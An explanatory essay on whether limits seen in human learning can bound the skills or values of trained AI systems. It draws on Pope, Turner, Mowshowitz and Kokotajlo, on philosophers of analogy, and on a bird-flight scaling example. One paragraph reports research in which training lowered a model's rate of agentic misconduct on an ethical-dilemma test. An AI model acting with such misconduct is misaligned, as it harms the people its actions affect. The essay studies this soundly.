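# Whether analogies to human learning can bound the capabilities of trained AI systems

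## The question and where it was posed

Analogies to human learning draw conclusions about artificial intelligence from what happens when people learn. They come up often because today's leading AI systems also learn, gaining their abilities through training rather than having engineers program them in line by line. People get their skills, and to a large extent their values, from long experience that nobody can yet fully describe. If people hit limits in that process, the question is whether a system trained in a similar way will hit them too.

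A chess player who studies for thirty years might improve quickly for the first ten and hardly at all after that. Someone might infer that practice stops helping people at a certain point, so a machine that learns from practice will level off somewhere near that point. A similar argument could be made about caring. Many people treat their equals decently but treat farm animals, over which they have nearly complete power, much worse. Someone might infer that a machine that came to care about people the way humans do would stop caring once it was far more powerful than they are.

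Both arguments infer a limit in a machine from a limit observed in people, based on the assumption that the two learn in similar ways. Either argument can fail because the similarity is too weak, or because something no person has done may still be possible for a learning process of the same kind.

### How a system learns, and how a person does

A neural network is a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train a language model, engineers first give the network stretches of text and have it assign a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. They then compare its guesses with the fragment that actually came next. The penalty for one stretch of text, which engineers call the loss, is

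$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the fragment at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the network gave it. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to what the text really contains. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent works out, for each weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and nudges every weight in that direction. Engineers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts of chemistry by hand; the network ends up with whatever helped it guess.

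The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces a whole answer, or a series of actions such as writing and running a program, and the engineers attach a score to the result. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without giving the network a text to match.

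Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, told Filan (2023), who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, that human brains learn in much the same way as language models. On his account, most of a person's thinking comes from predicting what the senses will deliver next, and reward steers the result. He described language models as prediction with "a little bit of RL" (reinforcement learning) on top. That was a fair description of models at the time, but the proportions have since shifted. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability gains come increasingly from post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on data and where reinforcement learning usually takes place.

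The human half of Pope's comparison is *within-lifetime learning*: what one brain learns between birth and death. Evolution is a separate process, which changed the human genome over many generations and so shaped the learner rather than the lessons. A woman's command of French and her fondness for a particular dog are products of within-lifetime learning. That she has a brain able to acquire either is evolution's doing. The two processes also keep their results in different places. Where a species has no culture, as Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, death wipes out whatever each generation learned, and only changes in the genome get through to the next. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical jump in AI capability that existing safety methods fail to survive.)

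The quantity that training raises or lowers isn't necessarily the trained system's goal, though the two are often confused. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, learned by minimising prediction loss, but Pope told Filan that GPT-4 doesn't have this as a goal, except perhaps under some very odd prompt. If that's right, nobody can infer a system's goals from the formula above. They would have to know what training does to the learner, which is just as hard to work out when the learner is a person.

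### Ceilings, existence proofs and cost estimates

To say that human learning "bounds" what a trained system can do might mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

A *ceiling* is a claim that no system produced by a given kind of process can exceed a stated level. For example, someone might observe that no person has ever learned to speak a thousand languages fluently, and conclude that nothing that learns languages from examples ever will. A ceiling is a very strong claim because it covers systems nobody has built yet.

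An *existence proof* is a real case showing that some process can reach a given level of ability. Nearly every child becomes a fluent speaker within a few years, mostly from hearing the people around them talk. So at least one learning process can produce fluency from that much speech. This doesn't show what lies above fluency or whether the same process could reach it.

A *resource estimate* uses what people need to reach a level of capability to estimate how much data, computation or time a machine will need. For example, one might reason that because a surgeon trains for ten years or more, a machine will need roughly ten years' worth of surgical experience. Such an estimate can be far too high or far too low, and even an exactly correct one need not mean that the level is out of reach.

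The logic connecting these is simple. Write $P$ for the set of all systems that a kind of process could produce. A ceiling at $c$ and an existence proof at $e$ are then

$$\forall s \in P:\ \text{level}(s) \le c \qquad\qquad \exists s \in P:\ \text{level}(s) \ge e.$$

One case with $e > c$ refutes the ceiling, but no number of cases at or below $c$ establishes it, because they are only a sample from $P$. If every case is a person, the sample includes only learners with human brains and lifespans. Still, if a thousand people try hard to pass some level and none does, that is evidence that the level is difficult. How strong that evidence is for machines depends on what stopped the people.

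Skilled people show that *human level* on a task, meaning the performance those people reach, is possible. It is easy to mistake this for a ceiling by going from "this process produced experts" to "this process produces experts and nothing better". An estimate of the resources needed to learn a task can also be mistaken for a ceiling, but that takes the extra premise that nobody can supply those resources. A lifetime strictly limits how much one surgeon can practise, but not how much experience a developer can gather by running many copies of a program and training on all their experience together.

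### Skill and caring

The chess argument and the farm-animal argument differ in subject as well as strength. The chess argument is about capability, how well a system performs, while the farm-animal argument is about *value formation*, the process by which a person comes to care about particular things during life. A limit on capability shows up as a score that stops rising. If value formation is limited, a process that makes people care about each other would produce something else in a much more capable learner, even though that learner might do brilliantly at every task.

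Pope gave Filan an example of how values differ from skills within one person. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would have no reason to refuse a pill that reversed this by improving her JavaScript. But she wants to go on being a good person, and wouldn't treat losing that as a mere change of skills. On Pope's account, values affect which plans come to mind at all. People asked how to get somebody's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Values also affect how people rank the plans they have thought of. Filan objected that much of what comes to mind first is only habit or convenience, which nobody would count as a value. Pope agreed that the line between values and other dispositions is partly social, since people tell each other which preferences to keep. Pope added that people also endorse some of their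 own dispositions on reflection and not others.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that current AI systems solve expert-level problems but are not constrained by the norms and institutions that restrain people. They use "alignment" to mean the problem of getting AI systems to behave in ways people prefer.

There is also some direct evidence on how training shapes conduct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Its rate of misconduct fell to zero on a test in which the model faced a dilemma itself and acted on its own, using software tools. This surprised the researchers because the training data contained only conversation, and it shows that what a model learns from giving advice can carry over to how it acts. Training on documents about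 Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and invented stories about admirable AIs also improved conduct, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Neither experiment tested whether these effects would hold in a far more capable system.

Pope gave Filan two reasons for wanting a machine to acquire values the way people do. The modest one is that developers who want a system to respect human values ought to know what those values are and where they come from. The ambitious one is that the safest way to reproduce something you only half understand may be to rerun the process that made it. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures every visible point more exactly than a human copyist could, but if the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint turns out to be what mattered, the copyist will have reproduced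 some of that without trying to, and the photograph none of it. Pope granted that the photograph is better if you know everything you want to preserve, but he doesn't think anyone knows that about human values.

This plan depends heavily on its mechanism scaling, meaning that the mechanism keeps producing the desired result as the learner's capability, size or training grows. A faithful copy of the process behind human kindness would also include anything that makes that process break down.

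### The 2022 post and the exchange beneath it

In July 2022 Pope and Alex Turner, who later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, published a post about this on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers share their work. Turner wrote the text and credited Pope with the habit behind it of asking how people manage any given part of the alignment problem.

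His main example was diamonds. Researchers had long used the toy problem of writing a program, with unlimited computing power if needed, that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. The hard part is getting the program to value diamonds in the world rather than its own sensor readings, and to keep valuing them when its model of physics changes. Some had attacked this through AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a perfectly rational agent. Turner complained that there was little evidence for focusing on AIXI, whereas some people do value diamonds, so there must be a true causal account of how a mind comes to value them. One commenter replied that they knew of nobody who values diamonds for their chemistry, and that clever marketing explains most of the appeal. This doesn't hurt the argument much, since, as another commenter pointed out, dogs or relatives would serve equally well as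 examples.

Turner then imagined an alien visitor who says its people solved alignment some time ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them, perhaps with crude reward signals such as a circuit that responds to a certain carbohydrate, and some of the computers ended up with the listener's own values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works above human intelligence or on other hardware, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind for inspection. These computers are people, and Turner argued that studying them should be a top priority for many researchers whether or not the method scales. He acknowledged that human values might be too messy to learn from. In the terms above, he offered people as an existence proof and left open the question of a ceiling.

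The comments took up that open question. One commenter wrote that many people had already thought about how humans end up aligned with one another, and had concluded that many of the mechanisms wouldn't generalise. The commenter gave the example of power. People are roughly matched in strength, they are not very aligned with animals, and a person who had held all the power in the world since birth, and had learned to settle any conflict by destroying the other side, would probably not turn out kind. Others in the thread brought up loving parents, who have far more power than their small children. The original claim was about many mechanisms, though, not all of them, and a follow-up comment narrowed it to those people had thought of.

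A reply rejected both the conclusion and the usual reasoning behind it, arguing that nobody understands human value formation well enough to say whether its mechanisms would carry over to a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual tasks. The response to this objection partly conceded it, but argued that how much one needs to know depends on the subprocess, meaning one distinguishable part of value formation, such as sympathy or imitation. One can rule out some subprocesses with little information, while others require more. Without a complete list, though, nobody can exclude an unknown subprocess that scales more easily.

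By that stage, the two sides disagreed about how much a person must understand about a mechanism before dismissing it. Neither side was defending the crude argument about power that opened this section, and neither had claimed to prove a ceiling or to know that human value formation scales.

That disagreement was about values, but a disagreement about skill takes the same form. People level off at chess or surgery, and some of the reasons (a short life, limited memory) seem likely to limit any learner that shared them. Nobody has a full account of how people acquire expertise either, so the same reply applies, with the same concession that some parts are easier to judge than others. Claims about skill are easier and less risky to test, however. Anyone can build a system, score it against the best people at the task, and drop the claimed ceiling if the system wins. The decisive test for value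 formation would need a learner far more capable than people, and by the time somebody has built one, a wrong guess about its values may be very hard to undo.

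## Which human process AI training resembles, and when a likeness supports a conclusion

The relevance of a chess player's plateau to a machine depends partly on which human process the machine's training is compared with. It could be compared most obviously with a player's thirty years of practice, but also with the centuries players spent working out openings and passing them on, or with the evolution of the brain that does the practising. These processes run at very different speeds and meet different limits, so anyone arguing from one of them needs a reason for choosing it. Philosophers of science have long studied the general version of this problem, and several of their tests apply easily here.

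### How philosophers judge an argument from likeness

Someone who argues by analogy notes that one thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in some known ways, and infers that the target shares a further feature of the source. Here the source is human learning, the target is a trained AI system, and the further feature is a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think living creatures inhabited the other planets.

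The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table, with one column for the source (here, human learning) and one for the target (AI training). The entries fall into groups that John Maynard Keynes had named earlier. The positive analogy consists of known likenesses. For example, brains and neural networks both improve through a great many small adjustments. The negative analogy consists of known differences. For example, a person's learning dies with them, whereas anyone with the file can copy a network's weights. The neutral analogy is whatever holds of the source but nobody has yet checked in the target. If nobody knows what makes people level off at chess, then whether networks have the same problem is part of the neutral analogy.

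Counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences doesn't show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* likewise argues that two objects can share many properties without this being a reason to think they share any particular further one, unless there are additional premises.

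A closer likeness can even weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the analogy should make us more hopeful about life on ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars was less like Antarctica.

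Hesse's remedy was to require a causal connection in the source between the shared features and the projected one, and to reject the analogy if the target turns out to lack something essential. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to how fluids flow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers her causal rule a bit too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal. His guess was reasonable even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve likenesses to the thirteenth, and he wanted it tested by experiment.

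Paul Bartha, another philosopher of science, sets two requirements that are easier to apply. The shared features must be clearly connected to the projected feature in the source, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would test this guess by listing what the proof about rectangles relies on and checking whether any of that is known to be missing in three dimensions, rather than by judging how much rectangles look like boxes.

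John Norton argues that no general rule justifies analogies and that each one depends on facts specific to its case. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal scheme. The criteria provide a set of questions that have to be answered with facts about brains and networks.

### What a projected limit needs

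Suppose people stop improving at some task, and someone wants to conclude that a trained system will stop at about the same level. Bartha's demands turn into three premises:

1. Some identified cause is what stops people at that level.
2. The trained system has that cause too, at about the same strength.
3. Nothing else about the system lets it get around the cause.

The conclusion depends on the likeness in the second premise. If a network lacks whatever stops people from improving, their plateau is no evidence of where the network will stop, even if the network resembles a brain in many other ways.

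A toy model makes this clearer. Say that several constraints act on a learner, and that constraint $i$ alone would stop it at level $b_i$. The learner then reaches

$$\text{level} = \min(b_1, b_2, \dots, b_k).$$

In a made-up example, the hours in a chess player's life would cap her rating at 2,800, her memory would cap it at 3,000, and the way her brain learns would cap it at 3,600. She therefore stops at 2,800. A machine that learned in the same way, but had unlimited practice and memory, would reach 3,600. Watching people wouldn't reveal that limit, because no person gets near it. The human plateau therefore doesn't bound the machine, but this doesn't show that the machine can improve forever.

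Real constraints interact more than they do in this model. Better memory, for instance, might make each hour of practice more effective. The model still shows why the first premise is hard to establish. One has to know which constraint limits people now, not just which ones would limit them eventually.

The same premises apply to caring. If people treat farm animals badly because they have power over them, then the same cause would apply to a very powerful machine. If the main reasons are that people rarely see the animals and grew up eating them, those reasons might not apply to the machine.

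A stronger conclusion needs more support. L. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets suggestive because he concluded so little from it, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the other planets. A few relevant likenesses are enough to support a similarly modest conclusion, such as "Trained systems may level off for reasons like ours, so it's worth checking." An argument for a ceiling needs the second and third premises to hold for every system the process could produce. Turner's argument from the alien visitor needed only modest support.

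### Four candidates for the human side

Each candidate human process needs counterparts to the update rule that changes the learner, the training data, and the lasting result.

| Human process | Update rule | Data | What lasts | Limit it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Animals with more surviving offspring leave more copies of their genes | Who survives and reproduces | The genome | Very slow progress, over many generations |
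| Within-lifetime learning | Prediction errors and rewards change connections in the brain | One person's experience | A trained brain, until death | What one person can learn in one life |
| Cultural transmission | People copy, correct and add to what others know | Speech, writing, tools and new observations | Shared knowledge | How much survives the handover, and how fast people gather new evidence |
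| Evolution and lifetime learning as a pair | Selection between lives, brain learning within each life | Offspring counts between lives, experience within them | Only the genome | Slow gains, then a jump once learning can outlive the learner |

People who compare AI training to evolution usually match stochastic gradient descent to natural selection and the weights to the genome. Both processes accumulate small changes, but gradient descent gets a correction from every fragment of text, while evolution gets little more than a count of descendants at the end of a life. Pope told Filan on AXRP, Filan's podcast, that the genome specifies how the brain's cortex starts out but puts little information about behaviour there. Trained weights, by contrast, directly store learned knowledge, such as French and chemistry. One commenter beneath Pope's post on evolution thinks the genome plausibly encodes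 some high-level concepts, such as snakes, so this difference is probably one of degree.

Within-lifetime learning matches better on both counts. Brain connections correspond to the weights, and in both cases what lasts is the knowledge itself. On AXRP, Pope also mentioned an Anthropic experiment that mixed human preferences into a language model's training from the start, instead of adding reward at the end. He thought this brought training closer to the brain, where reward operates throughout life. But there are also large differences, since no person reads as much as a language model or can be run as a thousand copies.

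Pope himself says, in a footnote to his post on evolution, that he doesn't find within-lifetime learning all that informative, only far more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar. He also warned Filan that deep learning, like quantum mechanics, is very hard to reason about by analogy. An analogy misled some nineteenth-century physicists, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light they give off for the patterns of musical harmonics. The real explanation was entirely different and required quantum theory.

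AI training resembles cultural transmission in two ways. Language models are trained mostly on the lasting products of human culture, so a model begins roughly where a student with a vast library begins. Developers also now train models on text that other models produced, which resembles one generation teaching the next. Training can therefore resemble both individual learning and cultural transmission, because a single run looks like a lifetime of study, and a series of runs, each using some of the previous model's output, looks more like a culture.

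The two-level pair is the least clear, because people disagree about what the levels are in AI. In one version, the outer level is engineers trying out designs and the inner level is a training run. In another, the outer level is training and the inner level is a chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A later commenter on Pope's post asked whether very long chains of thought had made the evolutionary comparison reasonable. The reply was that training can adjust a model according to what is in the chain, whereas evolution can't write what an animal saw into its offspring's genome. After each chain, a model also keeps what it had already learned, including anything about human values.

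### Whether humanity's rise is evidence about AI

People often use the two-level pair to argue for sudden gains in AI capability rather than a ceiling. Human brains changed little while civilisation developed rapidly. If a small change in the learner was followed by an enormous gain in what it could do, perhaps an AI system will also surpass us with little warning. This argument is still an analogy, so it needs a shared cause, just as an argument for a limit does.

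Pope argued in 2023 that the cause isn't shared. Human culture saved a fraction of the learning that death wipes out in other species. He estimated the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts twenty years:

$$2 \times (20 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{9} \text{ updates per generation.}$$

Evolution makes one update in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still changes about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this account, brains did not have to improve suddenly. A great deal of learning had been lost whenever individuals died, and people found a way to pass some of it on.

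The figures are very rough. One part in 10,000 is an assumption, and so is the idea that one change in a brain counts for at least as much as one generation of selection across a whole species. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture is still a hundred times faster.

Pope continued that AI developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than spreading it over millions of small learners that they then delete. He quoted OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, which reports that the company predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it didn't need extensive tuning at full size. Researchers have tried two-level training, but one well-known method used only ten to forty times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer one, and later researchers got similar results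 after removing nearly all of the inner part. He thought that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to give the inner learner around a billion times more optimisation than the outer process and then let it run unsupervised.

Pope compared evolution to EVO-Inc., an imaginary carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn practically nothing from this, even though they also have to worry about fires. Pope concluded that if we understand why humanity rose so fast, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress at all. He still thought fast progress was possible, since AI systems might speed up AI research or go out and collect the data they need to improve, but he expected either to be less abrupt than humanity's rise.

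Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) called this standard far too strict, because nearly every historical comparison involves some difference in mechanism and the same rule would exclude most of them. He also thought Pope had made the conditions unfairly narrow, since it shouldn't matter whether a developer creates an inner learner deliberately, or whether its advantage is a billionfold or merely large. Pope had left open two routes to fast progress, in which AI systems improve AI training or gather new data. Both looked to Mowshowitz very much like human culture, in which people work out how to train other people and produce material to teach their children.

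Pope answered that his conditions described only what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, not everything that could go wrong with AI. That seems a fair reply to the complaint that the conditions were loaded, but it doesn't address the resemblance to culture.

Mowshowitz also argued that if civilisation had advanced slowly over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their descendants, we would surely expect something different from AI. The fact that history went differently must therefore be some evidence about AI. Pope replied that such a slow world is close to impossible, so the fast progress that did happen is not evidence either way.

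Both points fit into one line of probability. Let $R$ be humanity's rapid rise and $G$ the claim that learning systems in general tend to make such jumps. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(\text{not } G \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}.$$

Suppose $P(R \mid G)$ is 1. If the special facts about evolution made the rise certain even if $G$ is false, then $P(R \mid \text{not } G)$ is also 1 and the odds on $G$ don't change, as Pope says. If they made it 95% likely, the odds go up by about 5%. If they made it 50% likely, the odds double. So Mowshowitz is right that the rise is evidence unless it was bound to happen, though it might be very weak evidence, as Pope argues. Mowshowitz later accepted that if the path was inevitable, there would be no reason to cite it, and people should argue about the mechanisms directly.

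Much therefore depends on how confident we can be in Pope's account of culture. A few days after Mowshowitz, another critic objected that nobody understands what happened well enough to be confident. Many animals pass things to their young outside the genome, through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. In some areas of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it, which might provide considerable capacity for copying. If animals already had the means to save learning, it is unclear why the gains took so long to appear.

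The critic proposed instead that culture is a second evolutionary process, running on brains, which led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. Perhaps the bottleneck was finding one particular trick, rather than how much parents could pass on. In that case a sudden jump seems more natural, and something similar might happen with AI. We can't settle this by looking at people today, because thousands of generations of living with culture have since changed us. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but domestication didn't start because their wolf ancestors were unusually docile.

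Commenters replied that animals' ways of passing on knowledge are much weaker than language. A beaver inherits a dam but no account of how to improve it, and copying a movement doesn't tell anyone why it works. This is a good defense of the idea that accumulation was important, but it doesn't show that accumulation is the whole explanation. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Slow early accumulation could explain the delay, but so could a long wait for some discovery.

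A more direct problem for Pope is that AI systems lose some of what they learn. The same critic suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then checking in a fresh conversation whether it still knew. It didn't, whereas a person would have remembered. This is a little like an animal dying with what it learned. Nobody in the exchange showed that the waste was anywhere near a billionfold, so the objection doesn't restore the full analogy with humans. But Pope mostly argued that AI training wastes little, which is a separate claim from AI systems wasting little of what they learn.

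Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who published an opinionated review of the dispute in January 2025, had earlier commented on Pope's post. According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes noted that the language models of 2023 couldn't learn autonomously, whereas people can, and so could AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became extremely strong at chess by playing against itself. He said we should expect future language models to gain this ability at some point. Pope answered that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. In chess the rules determine who won, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no quick test for which of two scientific theories is better.

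That restriction is reasonable, and it would make such gains uneven across subjects. Letting a model test its own attempts also changes which human process it resembles. A model that only predicts human text mostly receives culture. Once it trains on its own successful attempts, it also adds to that culture, so comparing it to a student who only reads would leave out something important.

Pope's claim that culture sped up humanity's progress by preserving learning holds up well, but his claim that this fully explains humanity's rise is less certain than his conclusion requires. His claim that AI training lacks evolution's enormous waste is convincing for a single training run but weaker for a long series of systems that learn from each other. I would replace "no evidence" with "weak evidence", and forecasts still have to come mostly from studying AI development itself.

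The human process chosen for comparison also affects what we conclude about AI values. People use contraception, so they clearly don't aim at spreading their genes, and some writers infer that trained systems will also end up with goals their makers never intended. One commenter in the exchange doubted that human evolution is an example of this, since there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Pope objected that the inference treats humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral world and then moved to the modern one. But each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are two separate training runs. Mowshowitz didn't find this comforting, because if values depend so heavily on the details of each run, new systems trained on new data by new methods could have very different values from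 the old ones.

### One system, four different bounds

Imagine a model that learns chemistry from text and from problems with checkable answers. How good could it get?

If AI training's counterpart is one person's lifetime, the natural comparison is a chemist who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years, or 80,000 hours. The suggested bound is roughly what the best single chemist can know and do. If the counterpart is culture, the comparison is with the whole field. Ten thousand chemists working for a century (again, invented numbers) put in two billion hours, as much as 25,000 careers, and together they know far more than any one of them. If the counterpart is evolution alone, the comparison suggests an absurdly long wait, because evolution by itself has never produced a chemist who didn't need to study. The two-level pair suggests little progress for a long time and then a great deal at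 once.

These comparisons give different answers for the same model and task, so choosing between them requires looking at causes. A single chemist stops where she does partly because she can read only a small part of the literature before she retires. The model doesn't share that cause, so the lifetime bound fails on the second premise. The evolutionary bound also fails, because evolution is slow for the reason that it keeps nothing an animal learns, while training keeps what the model learns in its weights. The jump in the two-level case depends on a huge store of discarded learning, which nobody has shown to exist here.

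One limit on human cultural learning also applies to AI systems. Chemists can't always predict an untried reaction from existing papers, so sometimes somebody has to run it. Pope expects the same of AI systems. He argues that they can refine the data they already have but will find it hard to become competent in a new field without gathering evidence from it. In both cases, the missing facts aren't in the text the learner has read. This limit helps estimate the resources needed to learn a new field, but it doesn't set a ceiling on capabilities, because a system that ran experiments faster than people do would also learn faster. Pope's own example of rapid AI progress is a system that does this in biology.

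## Limits of a mechanism and limits of the body that carries it out

A chemist may stop improving because she has run out of time, because nobody can teach her anything new, or because she has reached the limit of what the human way of learning can achieve. Only the last of these limits would necessarily apply to a machine that learned the same way. One reply in the 2022 exchange made this point with birds: no bird can lift a ton, but far more capable machines fly by the same aerodynamic principles.

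### A bird ten times longer

If a bird were ten times longer, wider and deeper, with the same shape and materials, it would weigh $10^3$, or 1,000, times as much, because weight depends on volume. Its wings would have only $10^2$, or 100, times the area. Each square metre of wing would therefore have to hold up ten times as much weight, a measure engineers call wing loading.

In level flight, lift equals weight:

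$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L$$

where $W$ is the weight, $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ is the speed, $S$ is the wing area, and $C_L$ is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. A bird flies slowest when $C_L$ is as high as it can go. Both birds have the same shape, so that maximum is about the same for both, and the minimum speed is

$$v_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\rho\, C_{L,\max}} \cdot \frac{W}{S}}.$$

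A bird with ten times the wing loading therefore has a minimum speed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as high. The power needed is drag times speed, and drag is the same fraction of weight for both birds, so the power needed per kilogram is also about 3.2 times as high.

Muscle can't keep up with this. Each kilogram of muscle does roughly the same work per wingbeat in a large bird as in a small one, but large birds beat their wings more slowly. Suppose the beat slows by the same factor of 3.2, which is about right for birds of similar shape. Each kilogram of muscle then supplies 3.2 times less power just when the bird needs 3.2 times more, so the ratio of available power to needed power is ten times worse. In general this ratio falls in proportion to the bird's length. A one-kilogram bird with 2.5 times the power it needs could grow 2.5 times longer, to about 16 kilograms, before it had nothing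 to spare. (The 2.5 is made up, so the answer's closeness to the weight of real birds isn't evidence of anything.)

Kori bustards, among the heaviest living birds that fly, reach about 18 kilograms. The extinct *Argentavis* weighed about 70 kilograms. Chatterjee, Templin and Campbell calculated in 2007 that it was probably too heavy to stay in the air by flapping, and that it relied on rising air instead. An Airbus A380 can take off at 575 tonnes, roughly 30,000 times the weight of the bustard.

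The birds' limit came from their muscles, which don't appear in the lift equation. Engines supply much more power per kilogram than muscle, and their output doesn't depend on how fast anything can flap, so the same kind of lift can carry an airliner. Engineers could also change the shape. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had about 47 square metres of wing, or about 7 kilograms per square metre, roughly half the load on an albatross's wing. They could change the surroundings too, by building runways where heavy aircraft could reach the speed they need to take off.

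Lift has limits of its own. A wing needs air, so no wing will work on the Moon. But birds run out of power long before they reach most of these limits, so watching birds wouldn't show anyone where the limits are, just as the chess player's short life hid the limit on how her brain learns.

The flight example shows that every known case of a mechanism can be limited to some level of performance for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. It doesn't show that human learning is limited in this way. We can separate the limits of lift from the limits of muscle because we have a good theory of lift and because people have built aircraft.

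### Flight as a precedent for AI

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) used flight to argue against a common argument that powerful AI must be far off. According to that argument, brains have some important property that evolution took a very long time to produce and that nobody knows how to give to an AI system. Kokotajlo replied that brains would have many such properties even if a large, simple network were enough for powerful AI.

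His reasons are mostly about bodies. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile, and be much harder to deliver at birth. An animal that needed ten times as much experience would have a far longer childhood, when it is vulnerable to predators. Meanwhile, natural selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever ways to make do with a smaller brain and less experience can evolve with little additional search. We should therefore expect brains to be intricate and efficient whether or not intelligence requires it. An engineer who can make the network larger might not need most of those tricks.

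Kokotajlo used flight as evidence that extra power can substitute for design. He guessed that the important variable was an engine's power relative to its weight, and that people learned to fly soon after engines caught up with bird muscle on this measure. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine, which was close to bird muscle, and a research assistant collected figures for many other engines. The data fitted his guess. When people first flew, much about birds was still mysterious, including how they soared without flapping. For AI, he proposed network size and training time as the corresponding variables. He suggested that once developers could train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, the remaining details might take only a few years to work out.

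Kokotajlo called this weak evidence and wanted somebody to study other inventions with obvious biological counterparts. He was right to be cautious, since many things besides engines were improving around 1900. One commenter suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The sun proves that fusion can release energy steadily, and physicists have known for decades which temperatures and pressures they need, but there is still no commercial fusion power plant. A star holds its fuel together with its own gravity, which no reactor is massive enough to do. So a body can also supply something the mechanism needs, and the mechanism might work worse outside that body. The worry about power in the 2022 exchange has this form. If people are kind partly because other people are about as strong as they are, then a human limitation helps produce that kindness.

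The most serious objection to Kokotajlo's argument, which he raised himself, concerns data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. An AI system that learns slowly can still do well at call-centre work, where there are millions of examples, but running a company or designing new chips offers far fewer. By the time a slow learner had enough experience, it would have made many expensive mistakes, and the world might have changed so much that its skills were out of date. Larger networks learn from less data, but if the trend leaves them well behind people even when they are hundreds of times larger, increasing their size won't solve the problem.

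This objection is much better than pointing to the brain's complexity, because it gives reasons why AI needs the property and why larger networks won't acquire it. Kokotajlo thought it was a good argument but wasn't persuaded. He had made up plausible claims for it without checking them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued equally well that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Aircraft turned out not to need the efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it looked. Even if the objection is correct, it supports an estimate of the resources needed but doesn't establish a limit on AI's capabilities.

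### Sorting the limits on human learning

Human limits can come from the body, from the surroundings, or from the learning process itself.

| What limits people | Where the limit comes from | What developers could do about it in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | The body | Save the weights and carry on training |
| Skull size | The body | Add more weights and more chips |
| Energy supply (the brain uses roughly 10 to 20 watts) | The body | Use more electricity |
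| Neuron speed (a few hundred signals a second at most) | The body | Use chips that switch billions of times a second |
| Access to teachers and feedback | The surroundings | Provide simulators, automatic tests or a better teacher |
| The learning rule | The process | Change the rule, which means it is no longer the same process |

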